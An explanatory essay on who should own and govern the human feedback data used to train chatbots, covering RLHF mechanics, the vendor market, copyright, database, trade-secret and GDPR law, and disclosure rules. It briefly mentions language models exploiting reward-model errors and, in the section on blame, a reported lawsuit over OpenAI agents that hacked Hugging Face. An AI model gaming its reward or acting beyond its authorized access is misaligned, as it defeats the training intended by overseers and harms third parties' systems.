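# Who should own and govern the human feedback data that shapes AI models' values

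## What human feedback data is and who holds it now

Human feedback data consists of people's judgements about an AI model's behaviour, together with the prompts and answers they judged. Companies that build chatbots use it to train their models towards answers people approve of, and to test whether the training worked. Paid workers produce most of the data, and users produce some. The companies keep most of it private.

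Human feedback data includes people's rankings of model answers and their reasons for those rankings. One example comes from CoVal, a dataset in which OpenAI paired value-laden prompts with criteria written by members of the public. One prompt asks whether people should stop eating beef. One candidate answer covers environment, health, ethics and culture and calls the decision personal. Another tells the reader to stop, on the grounds that cows are sentient and eating them causes needless suffering. A rater (anyone who judges model answers, paid or not) ranked the first answer above the second, noting that it "gives the pros and cons" and leaves the decision to each individual.

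Several parties could claim that record. The rater supplied the judgement and wrote the note. OpenAI wrote the question in this case, but in many datasets the question comes from a chatbot user who may never learn that it was used. A data vendor, a company that recruits raters and sells their judgements, may have found the rater and checked the work. The developer, the company training the model, paid for the rating. People who later ask the model about beef could also have a claim, because the record slightly influences the answer they will get.

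In larger datasets, even more parties have claims. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 40,476 comparisons that the chip company NVIDIA published. The prompts came from two public archives of conversations between users and chatbots, and seventeen models wrote the answers. Two vendors, Scale AI and Translated, supplied more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. NVIDIA also needed a contract with the French developer Mistral before it could release answers from two of Mistral's models, and it replaced ChatGPT's side of the archived conversations with text from other models. So the maker of the model that wrote the answers can have a claim too.

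### The kinds of feedback

The most common kind of human feedback data is preference data: a prompt, two or more answers, and a record of which one a person preferred. NVIDIA's raters chose among six grades, from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, or marked neither answer as valid, and gave a reason in 10 to 50 words. Developers like comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, according to Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has commissioned such data, in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Developers usually train only on which answer the rater preferred, so much of the detail in a graded comparison is lost.

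A rating is a score for one answer on its own, say from 1 to 5. Under NVIDIA's guidelines, annotators give each answer separate ratings for correctness, coherence, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness. Most developers train on comparisons between answers and keep the ratings as secondary data.

Written feedback takes more work and carries more information. A rater may correct an answer, write a better one, or explain a choice. In Community Alignment, the dataset that accompanies *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), raters explained 44% of their 233,319 comparisons. Some raters now write the standards for judging answers. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), followed a former journalist, identified by the pseudonym Katya, who took work through the vendor Mercor. Katya joined several hundred people who wrote questions a user might ask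 a chatbot, ideal answers to them, and detailed lists of what made an answer ideal. Managers referred to the company buying the work only as "the client".

Users give feedback when they click a thumb up or down, or when a chatbot shows them two answers and they pick the better one. A thumb gives no reason for the rating, and outsiders often cannot tell whether a company trains on it or only uses it to measure performance. Paid raters can also see users' conversations. On a second job, Katya graded chats between a bot and what looked like real people, many of them in Malaysia and Vietnam, practising their English.

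Red-teaming records are logs of attempts to make a model misbehave, usually with a score for how far each attempt succeeded. They are valuable because they contain material that ordinary datasets discard. NVIDIA, for example, filtered out unsafe prompts before rating began and told raters to skip any that remained, including a novelist's request for the ingredients of a fictional bomb.

The instructions given to raters also belong on this list. They contain no judgements of particular answers, but they determine much of what those judgements will be. NVIDIA instructs raters to put helpfulness first and correctness second, to favour an answer that points out a false premise, and to lean towards the shorter answer in a tie. Raters following Mercor's *Example RLHF guidelines* have more discretion: they weigh helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness and explain any trade-off between them. Outsiders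 do not normally see a developer's real instructions, according to the slides for Lambert's *Lecture 8*. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022 and later took them down, but Lambert recovered a copy and hosts it.

Vendors may also affect the data. In NVIDIA's data, raters from Scale AI mostly expressed firm preferences, while ratings from Translated clustered around "no difference". Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors train their raters differently, but say Translated's prompts may have been easier.

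### How training uses the data

The main method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. The philosopher Steve Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks the rest into four steps:

1. Raters compare or rank different answers to the same prompt.
2. Where several raters judged the same answers, the developer combines their judgements, for example by majority vote.
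3. The developer fits a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate any answer, including answers nobody has rated.
4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The second step involves choices about which judgements to keep. NVIDIA collected three to five judgements per comparison and kept the three that agreed most closely. If even those three differed by more than two points, it discarded the item, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something. This rule makes sense for a coding question, but on a question like the one about beef, it would delete the disagreement that someone else might most want to study.

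The third step needs a way to turn choices into scores. Developers generally use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score rA and answer B the score rB, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and the probability rises towards 100% as A's lead grows. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change the probability. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

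Suppose raters prefer A to B 70% of the time. Solving the formula for the gap gives rA − rB = ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. A 90% preference would give about 2.2. The 70% gap is the same whether everyone leans mildly towards A or seven in ten people insist on A and the other three insist on B. Anyone who holds the original records, with a label for each rater, can tell these cases apart, but the reward model alone is not enough.

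In the fourth step, the language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, because the score only approximates what people want. Developers therefore add a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model but still need the same kind of comparison data, which they use to train the language model directly.

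Feedback is called on-policy when the answers being judged come from the model being trained or a close relative of it. Reinforcement learning proper uses a stricter definition, under which the data must come from the latest version of the model, but Lambert notes that people who work on chatbots accept data from the current family of models. On-policy feedback is more useful because each model has its own phrasing and typical errors, and feedback on its own answers does more to correct them than feedback on another model's. NVIDIA's comparisons use answers from seventeen models that were popular in August 2024, so they are off-policy for nearly anyone training a model today. A developer who wants on-policy data usually has to commission new feedback, which becomes less useful as the model changes.

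### How developers buy it, and who ends up with it

Lambert's textbook gives an unusually frank account of the trade in human feedback data. It draws on one practitioner's experience, but few other buyers have described theirs in public.

Vendors can organise only so many good raters at once, and they favour buyers with large budgets and famous names, so a newcomer may struggle to get data quickly. Some vendors discount the first batches to attract customers. Once a vendor takes on a buyer, the two agree on the instructions, which can be intricate and cover many corner cases. For subjects in demand, such as mathematics and coding, they also fix the schedule weeks ahead.

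The data arrives in weekly batches. Lambert's example of a smaller contract costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks. The buyer expects to throw out more of the early batches, while both sides are still working out what they want, and hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. An inexperienced team can still be paying in the final weeks for comparisons between answers from a model it has lost confidence in. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of this data is probably never used in a finished model. Some vendors have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action, and their default contracts often forbid the buyer to publish.

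The sums at the top of the market are much larger. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, according to a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026). About 91% of that came from developers of foundation models, and about two-thirds of its revenue goes to the people who do the work. Its customers include the competitors OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and it plans an office in Asia to win more clients there, including Chinese developers, as Osawa reported in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

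Not all of that money buys feedback in the sense used here. 硅星人's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on the Chinese side of the industry, describes vendors moving from labelling to supplying whole tasks, simulated software environments and automatic checkers. It also describes developers buying logs of how people use an app, at quoted prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440) per record. One app's founder told 硅星人 that, given such prices, a contact at the developer DeepSeek had advised giving up the product and selling the data.

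Developers keep most of the human feedback data they buy. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, nobody has released an open model together with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The weaker claim in the lecture slides, that there are "very few" such models, looks safer, because NVIDIA released its comparisons with the full guidelines and used its HelpSteer datasets to develop its open Nemotron models. Community Alignment has more than five times as many comparisons as NVIDIA's set, but it is a research dataset, not a record of how any leading chatbot was trained. Teams that cannot afford a vendor often use AI feedback, in which a model does the judging, or a reward model that someone else has trained.

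Vendors also hold data, and it can leak. A four-terabyte leak at Mercor led to a class action, and Meta suspended its work with the company.

### What "owning" the data could mean

"Owning" human feedback data covers at least seven separate powers, which different people can hold. The table compares a typical private purchase, based on Lambert's description, with NVIDIA's open release.

| Power | Private purchase | NVIDIA's open release |
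|---|---|---|
| To see the data | Developer and vendor; raters see their own tasks | Anyone |
| To use it for training or testing | Developer | Anyone who credits NVIDIA |
| To exclude others from it | Developer and vendor, under the contract | Nobody, once copies exist |
| To sell it | Whoever the contract allows | Anyone; the licence permits commercial use |
| To change it, by correcting, filtering or relabelling | Developer, and the vendor before delivery | Anyone, in their own copy |
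| To delete it | Developer and vendor, each for their own copies | NVIDIA for its own copy, but not for anyone else's |
| To decide what is collected | Developer, with some influence from the vendor | NVIDIA |

The power in the last row stayed with NVIDIA. Publication spread most of the other powers widely, but NVIDIA alone had already picked the prompts, set the standard for hiring raters and written the rule about ties. A proposal that deals only with access to finished datasets would not change who holds that power. A right to delete may also give raters less than it seems to, because erasing a record after a developer has trained on it does not remove its influence from the reward model or the language model.

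People who argue about who should own the data tend to mean different powers by ownership, and their positions fall into four groups. Some think developers should own it, because they pay for it, know how to use it and have to answer for the models it shapes. Others would give it to the raters, whose judgement and labour it records, perhaps through a data cooperative that the raters own and run. A third group wants a public trust, in which trustees manage the data under a legal duty to the people the models affect. A fourth wants open datasets that anyone can inspect, use and add to, so that no single body controls the data.

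## What the law allows anyone to own

Nobody owns a bare judgement such as "answer A is better" the way people own a house or a patent. There is no general property right in data, as Massey, Simperl and colleagues (2024) point out in *From co-generated data to generative AI*, a study for the intergovernmental Global Partnership on AI. Instead, several narrower sets of rules overlap and sometimes conflict, and contracts settle much of the rest. In the record about eating beef, for example, different rules apply to the question, the answers, the ranking, the note and the rater's identity.

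### Copyright in a click and in a critique

Copyright protects an original way of expressing a thought, but not the thought itself. The ranking contains almost no expression, because anyone who prefers the balanced answer has to record that preference in much the same way. The work behind a ranking makes no difference either, at least in the United States. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the Supreme Court refused to protect the listings in a telephone directory, however much labour had gone into them. A rival who came across the beef ranking could copy it without infringing copyright.

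A court would probably struggle to find originality in a single rating, although there is a respectable argument for protecting one by copyright. In *CDN v. Kapes* (1999), a US appeals court protected a guide to wholesale coin prices because each price was the publisher's own estimate rather than an existing fact. A score of 4 out of 5 for helpfulness is also an estimate, but the rater has only five scores to choose from, far fewer than the plausible prices for a coin.

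Written feedback is more likely to qualify for copyright. The rater's remark that the answer "gives the pros and cons" is too short and ordinary to qualify in the United States, where the Copyright Office does not register short phrases. European law is a little less strict. In *Infopaq* (2009), the EU's highest court accepted that even eleven words could qualify if they reflected the writer's own creative choices. A 50-word critique, a rewritten answer or one of Katya's lists of criteria would usually qualify, and the person who wrote it is normally the first owner of the copyright.

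Copyright in what annotators write rarely stays with them. Under US law, an employer counts as the author of what employees write on the job. A text commissioned from a contractor is a "work made for hire" only if both sides sign an agreement saying so and the text belongs to one of nine listed kinds, which include translations, compilations and answer material for tests. A vendor could argue that ideal answers to exam-style questions count as answer material for tests, but advice about eating beef doesn't fit comfortably into any of the nine. A careful vendor therefore also has contractors assign their copyright in writing. In Germany, where authors cannot transfer copyright itself, the vendor takes an exclusive licence, which gives it much the same control.

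The model's two answers probably have no copyright owner in the United States, because a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) that a work needs a human author to be copyrighted. If no one owns the copyright, Mistral's power over the answers in NVIDIA's dataset came mostly from its terms of use.

Copyright can also cover a dataset as a whole, but it protects only the creative choice and arrangement of the contents, so someone who extracted every ranking and reorganised them would take little that the law protects. The owner of the copyright in a critique cannot always stop a developer from training on it, because many countries allow some copying for text and data mining.

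### The EU's database right

A 1996 EU directive gives a separate right to whoever makes a substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting a database's contents, even if the database isn't original. For 15 years, the investor can stop others from extracting a substantial part of it. Raters get nothing from this right, however much of the content they supplied, because it goes to the investor.

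It is uncertain whether the EU database right covers preference data. In *British Horseracing Board v William Hill* (2004), the EU court held that money spent on collecting or checking existing material counts towards the right, but money spent on creating data does not. The board had drawn up its own lists of runners, so it could not use the right to stop a bookmaker from using them. A critic of the developers' claim could argue that a preference between two new model answers does not exist until somebody pays for it, so the developer buying it is funding its creation. The vendor could reply that the raters create the judgements and the vendor collects and checks them. That reply seems weaker where the vendor also designs the task and writes the instructions, but no ruling settles the question.

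The right is also limited to makers based in the EU or in countries to which the EU has extended it by agreement. NVIDIA and OpenAI's American parent could not claim it for databases they made themselves, but the Rome-based vendor Translated, which supplied some of NVIDIA's raters, might be able to. The United States has no equivalent right, so American developers rely heavily on secrecy.

### Secrecy and contract

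A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A large private collection of ratings can qualify, and so can the instructions given to the raters. The law protects this information against improper taking, such as a former employee leaving with the file. A competitor does nothing wrong by hiring new raters, showing them the same two answers and getting the same ranking.

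This makes secrecy a fragile kind of control. It ends once the holder publishes the material. OpenAI took down the InstructGPT instructions after publishing them, but could not make their contents secret again, though it might still hold copyright in the wording. Theft does not end protection at once, but a stolen dataset stops being secret if it circulates widely enough. The rule protects whoever controls access, normally the vendor or developer. A rater who remembers the beef question and describes it to a journalist may be breaking a confidentiality agreement.

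In practice, control over feedback data depends mostly on contracts. They can divide up powers over data that nobody owns, but they bind only the people who agreed to them. Their terms do not always favor the buyer. Lambert reports that vendors' default terms often forbid publication, so a developer that wants to publish its ratings might need the vendor's permission. A law that addressed only developers would leave vendors able to refuse.

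Outlier's *Privacy Policy* (2023), last updated in July 2024, governs raters' personal information on a rating platform owned by Scale AI. It defines "User Content" to include the text, commentary, questions and feedback that people submit in their tasks. Outlier may share this content with the customer who ordered the work, and with other raters who need it to complete their own tasks. It may also pass on personal information if somebody buys the business. The policy sets no fixed period for keeping the data. Raters "may" have rights to see, correct and delete their information, depending on where they live, and those who joined through a business partner must apply to that partner.

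Chatbot users get terms that look more generous. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use for customers outside Europe let users keep ownership of their prompts and give them whatever rights OpenAI has in the answers. A separate clause lets OpenAI use feedback without restriction or payment. So a user who asked ChatGPT about beef would keep the question and the answer, which have little value to a developer on their own, but OpenAI could freely use the click that records the user's preference. The terms also forbid customers from using the answers to develop competing models, which would give any company in NVIDIA's position a good reason to remove ChatGPT's text from archived conversations.

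Massey and colleagues found that such terms often determine how much effect people's rights have in practice, and do not always work as intended. Whether the terms are legally effective is a separate question from whether clicking "agree" is real consent, or whether users can find the setting that keeps their chats out of training.

### When a rating is the rater's personal data

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over information that relates to them if someone can identify them, whoever holds the information. These rights fall short of ownership because people cannot sell them, though they also cannot sign them away in a contract.

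Two rulings of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) determine how far this reaches into human feedback data. The first is *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017). Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked the accountants' institute for all the personal data it held on him, but it withheld his marked script. The court held that personal data includes opinions and assessments, and that information relates to a person when its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. Nowak's answers and the examiner's comments were therefore both his personal data, and the comments were also the examiner's.

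In the beef record, the rater is in the examiner's position. The candidate is a language model, which has no data protection rights, so the rater may be the only person the ranking relates to. When a vendor grades the rater's work, the rater is also in a candidate's position, and the grades and reviewers' comments are the rater's personal data, just as Nowak's marks were his.

A developer could also use the court's distinction in *Nowak* between examinations, which measure a particular person, and representative surveys, which seek information independent of that person. Most preference data looks more like a survey. OpenAI used the rater to find out which answer about beef was better.

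That argument became much harder to make after the CJEU's *EDPS v SRB* (2025). The Single Resolution Board, an EU body that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on whether they should get compensation. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes in place of names, without having told the writers it would. The General Court, the lower EU court, thought the data protection supervisor should have examined the comments' content, purpose and effect before treating them as personal. The CJEU disagreed, because opinions, as an expression of a person's thinking, are "necessarily closely linked to that person", according to its press release, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025).

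The case arose under the rules for EU institutions, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Rethinking Personal Data* notes that the court requires these concepts to be read the same way under the GDPR. The rater's note about pros and cons therefore looks like personal data wherever its holder can identify the rater. The ranking is probably personal data too, though the court ruled on written comments, not clicks.

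The same judgment also helped data buyers. Under it, pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the name, is personal data only for those who can realistically work out who the person is. If a vendor delivers the beef ranking labelled "rater 4127" and keeps the list of names, the ranking is personal data in the vendor's hands, but it may not be for a developer with no realistic way to get the list. Detailed notes or information about the rater's age, job and town could make it personal data for the developer too, by making the rater identifiable without the list.

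Even if it uses the code, a vendor covered by the GDPR would have to tell raters at the start about developers or other recipients of their data. The CJEU judged the duty to inform from the position of the organisation collecting the data, at the time of collection, regardless of whether the recipient could later identify the person.

Whether raters can rely on the GDPR depends partly on where the company they work for is established. The law covers organisations established in the EU even when the people whose data they handle live elsewhere. Someone outside Europe who rates answers for the EU-based company Translated can therefore rely on it, but a rater in Kenya working for an American vendor with no European establishment usually cannot.

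In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data, which would not necessarily include data that could identify someone. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reported in October 2026 that member states had agreed to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation. Talks on the final text could begin only after the European Parliament settled its own position, so the two rulings still describe the law.

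Some smaller changes could still matter to raters. The member states' text would make it easier for organisations to deal with "unfounded or excessive" data requests, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Workers sometimes use data requests for reasons that have little to do with privacy. Uber drivers used them to defend their employment rights, according to Turki (2026) in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus*, and a rater disputing a rejected task might want to do the same. *Digitaler Omnibus* also reports a European Trade Union Institute study, which concluded that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights.

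### What access and erasure can achieve after training

A rater with GDPR rights can ask for a copy of the ranking and note. The copy might not include OpenAI's question, because the CJEU held in *Nowak* that examination questions are not the candidate's data. A right to correction would not help a rater who had since become vegan and now preferred the other answer. The court ruled that a wrong exam answer accurately records what the candidate knew at the time, and a past preference is accurate in the same sense. The rater could insist on a correction if the vendor had attached someone else's ranking to their account.

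The right to erasure is limited. The court suggested that candidates might be able to have their exam scripts destroyed once nobody could challenge the result, because the institute would no longer need them in a form that identified anyone. Applied to ratings, this reasoning would let a vendor delete the link between a rating and the person who gave it, then keep using the rating.

Suppose the developer does delete the whole judgement. If ten raters produced the 70% preference in the earlier example, deleting one of the seven judgements for A would cut A's lead in the reward model's scores from about 0.85 to ln(6/3), or about 0.69. The scores change only when the developer refits the reward model, and the chatbot changes only after further training with the new scores. A real reward model also learns from thousands of other comparisons, so a single deletion would usually have a much smaller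 effect.

Regulators have stronger tools for data that a company obtained unlawfully. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said in a 2024 opinion that they could even order a company to delete a model. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete face recognition models built from users' pictures. These are penalties for misconduct, and an individual rater cannot demand them. For most raters, the realistic benefit of erasure is to keep a judgement out of the next model, and they must request it before the developer trains that model.

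### What developers must disclose

Two newer laws require developers to describe their training data to the public. The EU's AI Act makes providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, publish a summary of the content they trained on. The Commission's template of July 2025 covers every stage of training, including later stages that use human feedback. It sorts data by source: public datasets, private datasets from third parties, web pages, users, synthetic data and other sources. Providers have to disclose whether they trained on users' interactions, but the template has no separate category for paid ratings. Providers can also describe much of the private data in general terms.

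The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the Act allowed the Commission to start enforcing it in August 2026. Providers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to disclose information about their training data on twelve topics. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists these topics, which include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (a range will do), whether the developer bought or licensed the data, whether it includes personal information, and how and why the developer cleaned it. The law covers systems released since the start of 2022, and developers must make a new disclosure when fine-tuning materially changes a system. The law contains no penalties of its own,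 so enforcement would probably go through California's general law on unfair competition.

Elon Musk's company xAI is trying to have the law struck down. It argues that the summaries would force it to give up trade secrets without compensation, that the state cannot compel it to speak about how it builds its models, and that the law is too vague. It told the appeals court that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that it wants only high-level facts about a product and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

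In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continues. According to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), the judge accepted that datasets, and details about them, could hypothetically be trade secrets, but found xAI's claim too abstract. MLex (2026) reported that the judge saw a "distinct possibility", but not a likelihood, that xAI would win on free speech. The appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, so the duty remains in force.

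xAI's worry about rivals is hard to square with the summaries that companies have published so far. OpenAI's groups its data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. The rater who ranked the beef answers could learn from it that OpenAI trains on human feedback, but not whether that ranking was included, what instructions applied to it, or which vendors were involved.

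## The case for ownership by AI companies

AI developers seldom argue in public that they should own human feedback data. They claim ownership in their contracts and defend it when it is threatened, as xAI is doing in its suit against California's disclosure law. The argument for their ownership is still respectable, and it starts with how the work is divided.

A developer chooses the prompts, picks the models whose answers raters will compare, writes the rating standard and decides which judgements to discard. On one view, raters merely extend the designers' judgement to more answers than the designers could read themselves. The developer pays for all of this work, including the batches it discards, and takes the blame for the finished model. Somebody must be able to fix a bad instruction, remove a careless rater's work and retrain. If every rater had a veto over the records, a developer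 could plausibly blame a harmful model on judgements it was not free to change.

Exclusive control also gives developers a reason to pay for expensive annotation. Expert annotations can cost up to $100 each, according to the business news site Verdict, and copyright would not stop a rival from reusing the rankings. When developers hold their data separately, one can reward caution and another bluntness. Max Fenkell of the vendor Scale AI writes in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* (2026) that the data carries "the priorities of the labs that commissioned it". Finally, the data reveals raters' opinions and details of users' lives, and fewer people can see these in a closed dataset.

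### What payment buys

Paying for a task does not automatically buy every later use of the result, as developers know from their own dealings with vendors. Lambert's *Challenges operationalizing responsible AI in open RLHF research*, published in Interconnects, draws on working at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It describes several purchases of feedback that the company meant to publish, but legal discussions slowed or stopped the releases. Lambert compares the vendors to a sandwich shop that decides whether customers may eat the sandwiches they bought.

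If a vendor can sell a judgement and still forbid its publication, a rater could in principle sell it for one purpose and withhold it for another, but raters rarely get that choice. 凤凰网 reported that Katya, a former journalist who worked for Mercor, had to accept a background check and monitoring software along with the contract, and never learned what the project was for. A rater who doesn't know how her judgements will later be used cannot set a price that reflects those uses.

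Developers can reasonably reply that a dataset like NVIDIA's involves thousands of raters, and asking each of them before every training run would be unworkable. That justifies a broad licence, but the licence can still have limits. A contract could let the buyer train and test all its models on the records, and require fresh permission before the buyer sells the records to another company.

### Whether exclusivity pays for quality

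An invented example shows how exclusivity can determine whether a developer buys feedback data. Suppose a batch of comparisons costs $500,000, the size of Lambert's smaller contract, and would earn its buyer $800,000 if rivals lacked it but $300,000 if they had it too. A developer that can keep the batch to itself gains $300,000 by buying it, while one that must publish it would lose $200,000 and so doesn't buy.

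Now suppose a batch of data costs $500,000 and five developers could each earn $300,000 from sharing it. If they bought it jointly, they would earn $1.5 million in total. If each bought equivalent data privately, they would spend $2.5 million to earn the same amount. In this example, exclusivity is better than unfunded compulsory publication, but joint purchase is better than exclusivity if rivals can agree on what to buy.

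In practice, developers would save less by sharing, because each repeatedly needs feedback on its own model's outputs. Lambert notes that Meta collected preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. The waste from not sharing is probably greatest for prompts, rater training and methods for catching careless work, which should carry over between developers better than the comparisons themselves.

High spending doesn't guarantee careful work either. 虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes a Chinese order worth 5 million yuan (about $740,000) that passed through layers of subcontractors until the price per item was 1.5 to 3 yuan, or 22 to 44 US cents. The vendor labelled the first 5% carefully and padded out the rest. Large buyers responded by testing whether each vendor's data improved their models and permanently dropping vendors whose data didn't.

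Those tests support the developers' case, since a buyer with money at stake has a strong reason to catch bad data. But the tests catch only data that fails to raise a model's scores. 虎嗅网 also accuses vendors of building benchmarks and then selling developers practice material from the same source. Such material would raise the scores without improving the model.

### Blame and visibility

Developers are blamed for what their models do. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight US state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) describes a further suit, over OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, including its claim that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" and OpenAI's response that the claim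 is without merit. A rater whose feedback favored the worse of two answers is not a realistic defendant in any of these suits.

However, a company can be responsible for a product without owning everything that went into it. A carmaker can be liable for brakes it bought from a supplier. An AI developer needs the power to reject and correct the feedback data, and a licence could provide that power.

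Outsiders can judge a model's behaviour without seeing its data, but they have trouble finding the cause. If researchers asked a chatbot about eating beef, phrasing the question a thousand ways, they might find that it leans towards veganism. The raters may have favoured veganism themselves or been instructed to. The developer may also have discarded the questions on which raters disagreed, as NVIDIA did with its most divided judgements. Each cause needs a different fix. Critics can challenge NVIDIA's rule for discarding judgements because the company published it.

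A court can order a developer to produce its records, and a single owner makes it easier to know whom to ask. But litigation usually starts after the harm has occurred. The need for accountability is a good reason to put one party in charge of the data, but not to let that party decide who may inspect it.

### How well secrecy protects people

Even when a dataset is closed, the people who rate users' conversations can see personal information in them. Four contract workers hired through Outlier and Alignerr to review chats for Meta told Business Insider that users shared real names, phone numbers and email addresses. The workers saw unredacted personal data more often on Meta's projects than on similar work for other companies, according to Smith (2025). Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action in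 September 2026, alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without consent.

Raters have complaints too. The privacy group noyb is challenging how Outlier tracks its 900,000 workers, according to Euronews' *Why should big tech know what you’re working on?* (2026).

Publishing those chats would be worse, so confidentiality remains a strong argument against releasing records that identify people. It is a much weaker argument for hiding rater instructions or counts of discarded judgements, which don't identify anyone.

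### Scale AI and the limits of a developer's control

A developer that buys feedback usually has to trust a vendor with its plans. Scale AI worked for Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, which compete with one another. About $150 million of its $870 million revenue in 2024 came from Google, according to Verdict.

In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) reported that the stake carried no voting rights and valued the company at more than $29 billion. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work on "superintelligence" at Meta but kept a seat on Scale's board.

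Google was the first customer to react to Scale's deal with Meta. It had planned to pay Scale about $200 million in 2025, but within days it was planning to leave and talking to Scale's competitors, according to the Reuters report in Ada Derana's *Google, Scale AI’s largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025). Microsoft and xAI were reportedly looking to pull back too.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that the company would keep using Scale among many vendors, and that developers would slow innovation if they shut each other out (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI*). Days later, OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing Scale out. A spokesperson said that the wind-down had begun before Meta's deal, that Scale supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data, and that OpenAI needed more specialised expertise (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale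 AI work following startup's Meta deal*). So Meta's stake probably explains only part of Scale's losses.

Scale tried to reassure its customers. *What Meta's Investment Means for Our Customers, Partners, and Contributors* (Lennon and Levinson, 2025) promised that Meta would have no access to Scale's internal systems or customers' confidential information, and that Wang would be subject to conflict-of-interest rules. The interim chief executive, Jason Droege, said Meta had no "preferential access", according to Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal* (2025). The reports of customers leaving describe a fear that Meta would learn its rivals' plans, but they do not document a case in which it did.

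Scale carelessly exposed its customers' material. It ran projects for Google, Meta and xAI in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open and, in some cases, edit. Business Insider reviewed 85 of these documents, which ran to thousands of pages and included at least seven confidential Google instruction manuals, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*.

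A month after the deal, Scale cut about 200 employees (14% of its workforce) and 500 contractors (TechRepublic, *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment*). It then shifted towards building AI systems for companies and governments. In July 2026 it appointed Francis deSouza, formerly of Google Cloud, as chief executive (Dina, 2026, *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*).

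In December 2026 Scale dismissed dozens more people from the team that serves leading AI developers. It had about 1,300 full-time staff by mid-year and was aiming for revenue above $1 billion, according to *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal still lists OpenAI and Google among those developers. They may have come back, or the description may be out of date.

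Even with the stake, Meta needed other sources of data. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reported that Meta drafted some of its own engineers to label data, which contributed to the revolt in the 6,500-person unit. Meta was also a customer of Mercor, one of the newer vendors OpenAI had turned to.

Mercor had the same weakness as Scale, because it held several competitors' secrets at once. In late March 2026, attackers inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, a free tool that connects software to AI services. The infected versions were available for roughly 40 minutes. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the files stolen from Mercor included a user database and roughly three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. They may also have included the names and Social Security numbers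 of more than 40,000 people.

Customers worried more about their labelling protocols, data selection criteria and training strategies. Reports that the attackers obtained customers' datasets and project details were unconfirmed in early April, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). Meta suspended its work with Mercor and reportedly had not resumed it by July. OpenAI investigated but kept its projects running.

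After the breach, Mercor still raised $750 million in November at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation a year earlier, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. Osawa reported that Scale refuses to sell to Chinese developers, while Mercor is courting them.

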